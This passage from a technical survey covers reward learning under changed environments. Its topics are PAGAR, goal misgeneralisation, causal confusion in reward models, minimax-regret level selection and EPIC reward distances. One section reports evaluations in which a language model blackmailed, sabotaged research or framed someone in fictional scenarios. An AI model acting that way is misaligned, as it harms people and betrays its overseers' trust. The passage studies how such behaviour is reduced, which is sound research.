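The worst regret is a convex function of the protagonist's policy, so minimizing it is comparatively easy in theory. Finding the worst reward is harder, for the reason given in the previous section. With neural networks on both sides, the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best policy or the worst reward.

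### When PAGAR should find an acceptable policy

The paper's Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the exact solution is acceptable. It uses a second level of return for each aligned reward, U_ord(r), which is the highest level at which every policy at or above it ranks at least as high in the task as every policy below it. This level is never lower than U_acc(r).

The theorem also uses two quantities to measure how closely the learner can imitate. W_E is the smallest distance between the demonstrated trajectories and those of any available policy, where distance is how much the policy's trajectories must change to match the demonstrations. L_r is the most the return under r can change per unit of this distance. The conditions are as follows.

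1. The set contains an aligned reward. In addition, the largest gap between the best return and U_ord under any aligned reward is smaller than the smallest gap between U_ord and U_acc.
2. The quantity L_r W_E − δ is no larger than the gap between the best return and U_ord for each aligned reward, and is smaller than the smallest gap between U_ord and U_acc for each misaligned reward.

Suppose the set contains one aligned reward, with a best return of 1, U_ord = 0.9 and U_acc = 0.6. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, which satisfies the first condition. Suppose also that δ = −0.1 and that some policy reproduces the demonstrations exactly, so W_E = 0. That policy's regret is then at most 0.1 under every reward in the set. PAGAR minimises the largest regret, so its policy's regret can't exceed 0.1 either, and its return under the aligned reward is at least 0.9. An unacceptable policy would have a return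 below 0.6 and a regret above 0.4, so PAGAR can't choose one.

The theorem allows more regret under misaligned rewards. Even if the imitating policy had a regret of 0.25 under one of them, PAGAR's policy would have a return of at least 0.75 under the aligned reward. By a companion theorem, the chosen policy reaches U_ord, not just U_acc, if L_r W_E − δ is small enough for every reward in the set.

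The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. PAGAR picks an acceptable policy in the A, B and C example, which doesn't satisfy them whichever of A and B is better for the task. If A is better, U_ord and U_acc under reward 2 are both 0.9, which leaves no gap between them. If B is better, U_ord equals the best return, so the second condition allows no tolerance, but keeping reward 2 requires a tolerance of at least 0.15.

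Zhou and Li expect the first condition to hold more often in tasks that an agent either completes or fails, such as reaching a place while avoiding obstacles. In these tasks, good policies score far higher than bad ones under an aligned reward. They also consider it reasonable to assume that the expert has low regret under every reward in the set. PAGAR largely ensures this through the way it builds the set, provided the environment doesn't change.

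Another result shows that when standard IRL would have worked, meaning that it reaches an equilibrium and its best-fitting reward is aligned, PAGAR still finds an acceptable policy if δ is close enough to the best possible fit. The permitted distance is the gap between the best return and U_ord under that reward. A small enough tolerance is therefore safe, but how small depends on the task, which the learner doesn't know.

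### The same rule in an altered maze

None of these results requires the demonstrations to come from the learner's environment. But U_r(E) comes from demonstrations recorded in the source environment, while the maximum in J(r) is over policies in the target environment, which changes what the fit measures.

In the six-cell maze with the gap moved to the bottom, the recordings and the best policy in the target both score 7.29 under the true reward, so that reward fits perfectly. A copying reward that gives 1 for each of the expert's four state-action pairs also fits perfectly, because the recordings score 10 under it and so does an agent that pushes against the wall where the gap used to be. Pushing has a regret of 7.29 under the true reward and 0 under the copying reward. The detour has a regret of 0 under the true reward and 2.71 under the copying reward, where it scores 7.29 out of a possible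 10. Given these two policies, PAGAR chooses the detour.

This improves on both GAIL and the average-reward method from the previous section, each of which could leave the agent at the wall. However, as in that section, the result depends on the limit on reward size. If the copying reward gives 3 for each pair, it still fits perfectly, but the detour's regret rises to 8.13 and PAGAR's agent pushes against the wall.

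A shortcut causes a different problem by lowering the true reward's fit. If the top gap stays and a second gap opens between L2 and R2, the best policy in the target earns 9 under the true reward while the recordings still earn 7.29, so the fit is −1.71. A threshold of −1 would remove the true reward from the set, even though the demonstrations were optimal when recorded. If the target makes the task harder instead, the recordings earn more than any policy can in the target, so the true reward's fit J(r) is positive and even a threshold of zero keeps it.

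A blocked route also makes the theorem harder to apply. No policy in the altered maze can reproduce trajectories that go from L1 to R1, so W_E is above zero. The second condition then requires returns to vary little with the route taken. That may hold if the reward is given only on arrival, but returns would vary more if each step along the old route were rewarded.

### Tests in MiniGrid

Zhou and Li tested PAGAR in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for reinforcement learning. In DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a target square. In SimpleCrossing, it has to get through gaps in walls. The objects change position in every episode, and the agent sees only a small area in front of it and can't see past obstructions. The environment's own reward is zero unless the agent reaches the target. The learner never receives this reward, which Zhou and Li used only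 to score the finished policies.

The restricted view makes imitation harder than in an ordinary maze. In slides on the work, Zhou and Li point out that the human expert can see the whole environment. An expert who sees a gap in the far wall will turn towards it, but the learner sees only the bare floor in front of it and can't tell which way to turn. The recordings can therefore contain different actions for the same view.

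They ran PAGAR on top of two existing methods, GAIL and variational adversarial imitation learning (VAIL). VAIL adds a limit on how much information the classifier can extract from each state-action pair. The baselines were GAIL alone, VAIL alone, and IQ-Learn, which learns the value of each action directly from the demonstrations. IQ-Learn has no explicit reward for an adversary to adjust, so PAGAR can't run on top of it.

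| Demonstrations | Where the learner trains | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from DoorKey (6 × 6) | DoorKey (6 × 6) | GAIL, VAIL, IQ-Learn |
| 1 from DoorKey (6 × 6) | DoorKey (6 × 6) | VAIL |
| 10 from SimpleCrossingS9N1 | SimpleCrossingS9N1 | GAIL, VAIL, IQ-Learn |
| 1 from SimpleCrossingS9N1 | SimpleCrossingS9N1 | VAIL |
| 10 from SimpleCrossingS9N1 | SimpleCrossingS9N2 | GAIL, VAIL, IQ-Learn |
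| 10 from SimpleCrossingS9N1 | SimpleCrossingS9N3 | GAIL, VAIL, IQ-Learn |
| 10 from SimpleCrossingS9N1 | FourRooms | GAIL, VAIL, IQ-Learn |

S9 stands for a nine-by-nine grid, and the number after N is how many walls cross it. FourRooms has four rooms connected by gaps. The ten demonstrations averaged a return of 0.92 in DoorKey and 0.93 in SimpleCrossing. The highest possible return is just under 1, so the expert was close to optimal.

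When the learner trained in the same kind of environment as the expert, PAGAR with ten demonstrations reached high returns in relatively few steps. With a single demonstration, PAGAR on top of VAIL still learned good policies and needed considerably fewer steps than VAIL alone. In the three transfer tests, PAGAR outperformed all the baselines. Zhou and Li present these comparisons as learning curves and don't tabulate the final returns.

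They also checked whether the result depended on the form of the classifier. In one version of GAIL, the classifier scores each action independently. In the other, its scores for the actions in a state must sum to one, which restricts the rewards it can represent. PAGAR needed fewer samples than GAIL in DoorKey with either version. They repeat the comparison in SimpleCrossingS9N2 in an appendix.

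### How much the transfer tests support

The transfer tests, which Zhou and Li call zero-shot, use imitation in the new maze, so both the reward and the antagonist adapt as the learner practises there. The baselines ran in the same way, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but it doesn't test reward transfer.

The changes in these tests are also milder than the name "dynamics mismatch" suggests. In all four environments, moving forward works the same way and walls block the agent. Only the layout changes, and with it the probability of what the agent will see next. The layout also varies within the source environment, SimpleCrossingS9N1, because the wall moves between episodes, so ten demonstrations can show the expert getting past a wall in several places. A test in which "left" turned the agent right, or in which the floor became slippery, would be closer to the cases that the theory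 in earlier sections covers.

PAGAR also outperformed the baselines in the environments where the demonstrations were recorded. Its lead in the transfer tests may therefore come from learning faster or making better use of a few demonstrations, rather than from handling a change of environment better. Separating these explanations would require comparing how much each method's performance drops from source to target.

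The source of the improvement is also uncertain. Besides the adversarial reward, PAGAR has a second policy, the antagonist, whose trajectories help to train the first. No baseline has a second policy without the adversarial reward, so the extra experience could account for some of the gain. It is also unclear from the descriptions of the learning curves whether the step counts include the antagonist's steps. If they don't, PAGAR's advantage in sample efficiency is overstated.

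The choice of δ is the weakest link between the theory and the tests. Zhou and Li recommend starting with a small tolerance and adjusting it according to how well learning goes. For the navigation tests, they list δ = 0.8 with VAIL and δ = 1.2 with GAIL. Using one value per method for all the mazes is better than tuning it separately for each. But judging how well learning goes requires a measure of success at the task. A researcher using MiniGrid can check the environment's own reward, which isn't available to someone who has only demonstrations. Tuning δ would be practical if a person could inspect the trained agent and recognise success, but the inspection would add information about the task beyond the demonstrations.

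A policy that scores well doesn't confirm that the set contained an aligned reward, because PAGAR might have found that policy by luck. The third row of the δ table shows the reverse case, in which the set contains an aligned reward and PAGAR still picks C. Checking alignment directly would require knowing which policies are acceptable. The theorem gives conditions under which the method works, but without that knowledge a user can't establish that it will work in a particular maze.

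Zhou and Li leave state-only AIRL out of the navigation baselines, although they discuss AIRL and borrow its formula for extracting a reward from a classifier. Restricting the reward to depend only on state, as this version of AIRL does, ought to help in these mazes and in the older one with the moved wall. They could have run AIRL in the target like the other baselines, or used it to learn a reward in SimpleCrossingS9N1 and retrained on that reward elsewhere. The second comparison would test whether keeping many rewards is better than restricting the form of one.

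Zhou and Li's tests on simulated robots give some indirect evidence, though the robots' bodies and surroundings stayed the same. They combined PAGAR with f-IRL, the state-only method that did about as well as AIRL on the disabled ant. PAGAR matched f-IRL's returns and needed far fewer iterations on the ant and a two-legged walker. Compared with GAIL and VAIL, it usually reached similar returns in fewer iterations, about half as many on the half-cheetah. These tasks give graded rewards for speed or distance, and the smaller differences fit the expectation that PAGAR helps most when a task has a clear success or failure.

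PAGAR can also learn from a fixed dataset, without interacting with the environment. Zhou and Li combined it with RECOIL, which learns to imitate an expert from recordings of the expert and a larger set of random behaviour. They averaged the scores over four runs.

| Robot | RECOIL | RECOIL with PAGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.9 | 111.2 |
| Half-cheetah | 80.8 | 92.9 |
| Two-legged walker | 108.4 | 108.4 |
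| Ant | 113.3 | 121 |

The half-cheetah's scores improved most and became far more consistent, with the reported spread falling from 17.6 to 0.1. This version of the method differs considerably from the one used in the mazes. It learns a reward that can depend on the next state, uses a simplified adversarial term that Zhou and Li describe as heuristic, and gives that term a fixed weight of 0.001 instead of enforcing a threshold δ. The scores suggest that challenging a policy with alternative rewards can help even when the learner can't explore, but they provide no evidence about new dynamics.

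## When a learned goal fits training and fails elsewhere

An agent that did well in the source environment can move competently towards the wrong thing in a new one. At least three errors produce this behaviour. Suppose a piece of cheese always lies in R2 of the six-cell maze during training, and someone later moves it to L3.

1. An IRL algorithm sees an expert walk to R2. A reward for reaching cheese and a reward for being in R2 explain every demonstration equally well, and the algorithm returns the reward for being in R2.
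2. In a few demonstrations, the cheese lies elsewhere and the expert goes there instead. These demonstrations count against the reward for R2, but it fits all the others, and a neural network trained on the data learns it anyway.
3. A designer writes the correct reward for cheese and trains a policy on it, in mazes where the cheese is always in R2. The policy learns to walk to R2.

After the move, all three agents start in L2, beside the cheese, and walk away from it. If they practised in the new maze, the agent with the correct reward would earn nothing in R2 and, with enough exploration, would learn to go to L3. The other two would keep earning reward in R2. A wrong policy is therefore a problem for policy transfer, while a wrong reward also spoils reward transfer, however long the agent practises.

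*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In most of their examples, the designer specified the reward correctly but the agent learned the wrong policy.

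### Rewards that the training data leave open

One example from Shah and colleagues is a case of reward ambiguity. An assistant learns to book flights from a customer's past choices, modelling the customer's reward as a weighted sum of price, number of stops and whether the flight is at night. Twice, the customer picks the only non-stop flight on offer, which leaves at night. The customer's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but weights of 1, −5 and 2 predict both choices just as well. An assistant with the second set of weights seeks out expensive night flights, and in the test case it books the flight the customer would like least.

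Inverse reward design, the method behind the earlier example of a robot that meets lava, tries to keep track of such gaps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from a reward that a designer has written by hand, and the robot treats it as evidence about the true reward instead of as the true reward itself. They assume that the designer had a particular training environment in mind and tended to choose a reward that would produce good behaviour there. If the true reward has weights w*, the probability that the designer writes weights w is proportional to

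exp(β × the true return, in the training environment, of a robot that follows w),

where β measures how good the designer is at the job. With no lava in training, every possible weight on lava remains exactly as plausible as it was before the designer wrote anything, even if the written reward sets it to zero.

The robot then draws a sample of plausible rewards and picks the route that does best under the least favourable of them. Suppose the direct route crosses one lava cell, a detour reduces the reward by 2, and the sampled weights for lava run from −10 to 10. The direct route could reduce the reward by 10, so the robot takes the detour. It would also avoid the unfamiliar cell if it contained a pot of gold, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the robot should eventually ask the designer about cases like this.

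Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to one feature everywhere doesn't change the ranking of routes under any single reward, but it can change which route has the best worst case. The version that worked best in preliminary tests measured each route against the features the robot would typically collect in the training environment.

The exact calculation takes too much computation, because it requires planning under every reward the designer might have written. One approximation works out how a robot with the written reward would behave in training, treats that behaviour as expert demonstrations, and runs IRL on it. The ambiguity of IRL is useful here, because it shows where the written reward can't be trusted.

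The tests used gridworlds of dirt and grass, and only the test maps contained lava, in 5 per cent of their cells. A robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. This was also true when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements of each cell. The designer had used such measurements to fit a reward for dirt, grass and targets. Results were much worse when the measurements first went through a classifier with only those three categories, because it could label a lava cell as a target. The method also assumes that the true reward is close to some weighted sum of the features, which may not hold when the features are raw sensor readings.

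In another version, two sensors gave the same readings for every cell in training, but only one of them identified lava as a target. A reward based on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

### Relying on a correlated feature

Inverse reward design can hedge between two sensors because it considers many rewards. Most learning methods fit a single function, which may rely on whichever of several correlated features is easiest to use. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes this problem in behavioural cloning. In its main example, a network learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded driver's actions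 very well, but on the road the light stays off until the network brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard has to rely on seeing a pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives better.

They reproduced the effect in five simple control tasks and video games by adding the expert's previous action to what the learner sees. The learner then earned lower returns, although it predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. They also cite another group's results from a driving simulator, where adding the car's past positions improved the predictions but raised the average number of collisions from 3.4 to 6.5. The number varied widely in both conditions.

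Their remedy is to train one network that can imitate the expert from any subset of the features, and then to find out which subset works. The learner can try subsets and compare the total rewards, or ask the expert what to do in the states where the resulting policies disagree most. In two control tasks, trying subsets identified the right features within tens of episodes. However, this requires the true total reward of each episode, which an IRL learner doesn't have. Asking the expert didn't work in the video games. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that the problem is still unsolved. Each known case has needed its own fix, and the only general remedy, repeatedly consulting the expert during training, is burdensome.

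Reward models have the same weakness as cloned policies, which contain no reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on comparisons between pairs of trajectories. They generated the comparisons from a known true reward, so they could check the results. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they used about 52,000 comparisons, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

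| Task | Comparisons the learned reward predicts correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score, so poor optimisation doesn't explain the failures. In the feeding task, for example, the learned reward gave 277 to the policy trained on it and 124 to the much more successful policy trained on the true reward.

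In the training data, the feeding robot almost always approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further back nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward moving back, and the trained robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement happened to go with slightly higher rewards in the data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

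Removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds helped greatly in the reaching task. It didn't help in the feeding task, where the true reward depends on the misleading feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. A model's accuracy on new comparisons was a poor guide to the behaviour it produced. After Tien and colleagues added noise to the comparisons, some models with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5 per cent. When they penalised the policy for straying from the states in the training data, it performed even worse.

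Neither the robots nor their surroundings changed in these experiments. Training on the learned reward alone took the robot into states that the data didn't cover. The retraining test that Ni and colleagues applied to AIRL and f-IRL would therefore expose this error even in the source environment. Adversarial IRL methods also have some protection against it, because a robot that began to spin during training would generate examples of spinning, and the classifier would learn that the expert doesn't spin. Tien and colleagues' models learned from a fixed set of comparisons, so they were never corrected in this way.

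### A correct reward and a wrong goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents can cope with levels they haven't seen. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, where the only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

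They made the coin invisible to estimate how often an agent runs into it by accident. Their agent missed the visible coin a little less often than the invisible one, so it wasn't completely indifferent to the coin. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, the agent earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin.

In Langosco and colleagues' tests, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of every level, and their agent then collected coins anywhere. A little variation isn't always enough. In a maze where the cheese always lay in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within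 a region around the corner during training, agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

Two further tests involved wrong goals other than reaching a place. An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. The designer's reward was correct in training but didn't determine which object the agent should prefer. In the other test, an agent in a maze earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

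Identifying the goal an agent has learned is itself an IRL problem, with the usual ambiguity. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which supports the first explanation. This change in dynamics separated two candidate goals, just as demonstrations from a second environment can separate two candidate rewards. The agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, assigned its highest value to positions just before the wall, so inferring the policy's goal from the critic would have given the wrong answer.

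A policy can also fail in a new environment without pursuing any goal. To distinguish this from pursuing the wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were seeking some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a simple rule for reacting to what is in front of it. On artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random after starting in an unfamiliar place. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

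Shah and colleagues found a case that nobody had designed to show the problem. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit five coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It could observe the reward it received for each correct visit and the penalty for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner, a bot programmed to visit the spheres in the right order. Following the bot earned no reward in itself, but it was an easy way to find the order.

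At test time, Shah and colleagues replaced the bot with one that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed this bot around the obstacles, collecting one penalty after another, and scored far lower than an agent that moved at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost much less reward. A penalty always meant that the last visit was wrong, so the agent had the information it needed in both training and testing. But the expert bot was never wrong in training, so an agent that would stop following a bad guide would have earned no more there than one that wouldn't.

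A learned goal can also fail later in the same environment. In a gridworld with monsters, shields and apples, only apples earn reward, but monsters inflict a penalty on any agent without a shield. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields instead of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

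Knowing the new dynamics doesn't correct a mistaken goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with learned models of the dynamics and the reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the dynamics model makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

### Letting an adversary choose the training levels

Varying the training levels works if someone thinks to vary the right feature. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose automating that choice with an adversary that looks for levels where the agent does much worse than it could.

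In this setup, the agent has a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, and there is a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. Returns lie between 0 and 1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy earns a return on the true goal that is more than C below the best possible. A training level is C-distinguishing with probability α, and a level in deployment is C-distinguishing with a higher probability β. All other levels are non-distinguishing.

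Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. No real algorithm finds the exact maximum, so suppose training stops within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, the algorithm may return a policy that is best for the proxy in every level, and that policy can fall more than βC short of the best return in use. For example, if the cheese lies away from the corner in 1 per cent of training levels, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so an algorithm with a tolerance of 0.01 could return it. If the cheese is never in the corner in use, and going there then loses more than 0.9, the policy is nearly worthless. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is, because that depends on which of the nearly optimal policies the algorithm tends to return.

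Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret over all levels, measured under the true goal. By the second theorem, a policy within ε of this minimum comes within ε of the best return on any mix of levels. Because the policy can see the whole level, including the cheese and the walls, a single policy could be optimal in every level. The minimum is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε in each level. A policy that always goes to the corner has a regret above 0.9 in some levels, so the method can't return it. If the agent sees only part of the level, the guarantee weakens by the smallest worst-case regret that any one policy could achieve.

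The adversary has to maximise regret rather than minimise return. Otherwise, it could choose a maze in which walls block every route to the cheese. Every policy gets no reward in that maze, so regret is zero and the agent learns nothing.

The theorem also covers changes in dynamics, since levels may differ in their transition laws as well as their starting states, as long as the new dynamics were among the levels available in training. In the six-cell maze, if the policy always went up from L2, an adversary that could move the gap would put it at the bottom.

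The guarantee relies on having the true reward in every training level, which an IRL learner doesn't have. An agent trained this way on a mistaken reward for being in R2 would learn to reach R2 very reliably, wherever the cheese was. PAGAR also minimises the highest regret, but it varies the reward and keeps the environment fixed, so it addresses uncertainty about the reward instead of the environment.

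### What the adversary finds in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the approach in three kinds of gridworld maze. In the first, the proxy for reaching the cheese was reaching the corner, and in the second it was reaching a dish where the cheese usually lay. The third had keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and for comparison also trained agents on no distinguishing levels and on only distinguishing levels. They tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

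When training levels were chosen at random, agents in the corner and key mazes pursued the proxy until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. In the dish mazes, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. The 2 per cent that sufficed in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

They compared random levels with two kinds of adversary. One stores levels in which the agent's regret seems high and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The other also produces similar levels by making small random changes to the stored ones. Both usually made distinguishing levels much more common than in the original mix. In the corner mazes, all versions of the adversary prevented the failure when only 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing.

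The best possible return in a level is usually unknown, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated it by the highest return the agent had achieved there. This worked badly in the maze with keys and chests. Distinguishing levels there had only three chests, so the agent seldom achieved a high return by luck, and its estimated regret was too low. The adversary therefore passed over the levels the agent needed, and the adversary that edited levels did worse than random choice. When a separate program calculated the true best return, the same adversary prevented the failure in all three kinds of maze, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000. Writing such a program is feasible for a small maze but not for most real tasks.

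An adversary also can't repeat a level that never occurs. When the original mix had no distinguishing levels, both failed in the main experiments, where the edits never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. In a further test, the edits could do this, and the adversary could then prevent the failure even when it started with no distinguishing levels. Someone still has to decide what the edits may change, and an adversary that can move cheese but not walls gives no protection against a moved wall.

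Inspecting the policy can also reveal the problem, at least in small environments. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies that are decision trees, whose rules a person can read. In a gridworld where the goal and the lava never moved, the rules showed that the policy solved that one layout without learning to look for the goal.

### Language models in new situations

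Language models can also behave well in training and badly elsewhere, although the evidence here concerns new situations, not altered dynamics. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios with acceptable responses reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for them, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more data to about 1 per cent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of a wider range of situations. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advises someone facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well on the test scenarios and gave the best result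 on an audit. These conversations both give reasons and differ in form from the test, so the audit doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reasons.

What a model learned earlier also affects how it generalises. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of their intended behaviour, before the usual fine-tuning on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the specification. The documents seem to act like a prior over rewards, which decides between explanations that fit the demonstrations equally well. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) found that training on such documents helps, but called it "not a comprehensive fix" for later training that covers too few situations or leaves the right motives undetermined.

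## Predicting whether a learned reward will transfer

Researchers found the failures in the previous section only by moving the cheese or replacing the guide and watching what the agent did. When an agent controls a robot or treats a patient, it would be better to predict such failures beforehand. The most obvious evidence, the policy that the learned reward produces in the source environment, is of little use for predicting how the reward will work in other environments.

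### What a good source policy leaves open

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. While A is available, the agent goes to A and its behaviour looks perfect. If A is unavailable in the target environment, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

A policy's success in the source environment may not come from the finished reward. In the maze with the moved wall, Gleave and colleagues found that the policy trained alongside AIRL's state-only reward scored −5.4 in the source, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. A new policy trained from scratch on the same learned reward, in the same maze, scored −27.3. Ni and colleagues' test of retraining in the source can detect this kind of error, but not a reward that is right in the source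 and wrong elsewhere. A retrained policy may also do badly because of the optimiser rather than the reward.

### Comparing two rewards directly

Gleave and colleagues instead measure how far the learned reward is from the true one without training a policy. Potential shaping can change every number in a reward without changing the best policy, so subtracting one reward from the other isn't a reliable measure. Their method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes the shaping before comparing the rewards.

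1. For each state s, compute m(s), the average reward for taking a random action in s and landing in a random state. Let m̄ be the average of m over all states.
2. Replace the reward for each transition with its canonical form, C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.
3. Do this for both rewards, and compute the correlation ρ between their canonical forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution.
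4. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

The second step removes the effect of shaping. For example, raising the potential of s lowers R(s,a,s′) and m(s) by the same amount, so the change disappears when the formula subtracts one from the other. The correlation ignores differences in scale. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

As a small example, we can compare the three-state world's true reward with the copying reward, which is −9 for choosing right in S, wherever that leads, and 0 otherwise. Both actions are available in G and D, where they do nothing, and γ is 0.9. For the true reward, m is 1 in G and 0 elsewhere. For the copying reward, m is −4.5 in S and 0 elsewhere.

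| Transition in the source | True reward, canonical | Copying reward, canonical |
|---|---|---|
| Left from S, to G | 0.6 | 5.85 |
| Right from S, to D | −0.3 | −3.15 |
| Staying in G | 0.6 | 1.35 |
| Staying in D | −0.3 | 1.35 |

With equal weight on all six state-action pairs, the correlation is 0.58 and the distance is 0.46, even though the agent goes left in the source environment under both rewards. If the coverage distribution comes from the world with swapped exits, the correlation is −0.58 and the distance rises to 0.89.

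Gleave and colleagues give a similar example in a three-by-three grid. Two rewards have the same best policy when moves are reliable, but on a slippery floor one of them makes a detour around a cliff worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

They also prove that the regret from training on the learned reward is at most

16 K ‖R‖ d / (1 − γ),

where d is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward. K measures coverage. For each transition that the best policies for the two rewards make, the coverage distribution must include it at least 1/K times as often as either policy makes it at any given step. The bound applies to any dynamics, but K depends on what the policies do in the target. If the coverage contains only source transitions and the exits then swap, no finite K exists. Uniform coverage of every conceivable transition avoids this problem at a price.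 In the six-cell maze K could then be as high as 180, and the bound would be informative only for distances below about 0.001.

### Distances in one maze and returns in another

In their main experiment, Gleave and colleagues learned rewards by AIRL, by regression on labelled rewards, and from comparisons between trajectories. They also built a reward, Mirage, that equals the true one except near a spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward using data from the training maze, then used each reward to train new policies in both that maze and one with the wall moved. The table shows EPIC distances for three coverage distributions: a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two. Returns closer to zero are better.

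| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return, training maze | Return, unseen maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
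| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Except for Mirage, rewards with small distances earned good returns in the unseen maze. This is limited evidence that distance predicts transfer, because every reward that failed in the unseen maze also failed in the training maze. Training new policies on the rewards in the training maze would have identified the same three failures. A sharper test would include a reward like the copying one, which works in the source environment and fails only after the change. The state-only result also conflicts with the original AIRL experiments, where policies trained on the same kind of reward solved the altered maze.

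How similar Mirage looks to the true reward depends heavily on which transitions the data covers. An expert almost never visits the false goal, so the two rewards look nearly identical on expert data. Only the mixture, which often gets around the wall and then wanders, includes enough of the transitions where the two rewards differ.

In a more recent test, EPIC separated reasonable rewards from arbitrary ones but didn't rank the reasonable ones by how well the trained policies scored. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes reward code and revises it after seeing the trained policy. On ten robot-arm tasks, the EPIC distance from the benchmark's own reward was about 0.2 to 0.3 for these rewards and 0.65 for random ones. Yet the correlation between distance and the trained policy's score was −0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on four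 others. The test didn't include rewards learned from demonstrations or a change in dynamics. It also computed distances using coverage from a competent policy, which the Mirage result suggests is too narrow.

### Transitions that cannot happen

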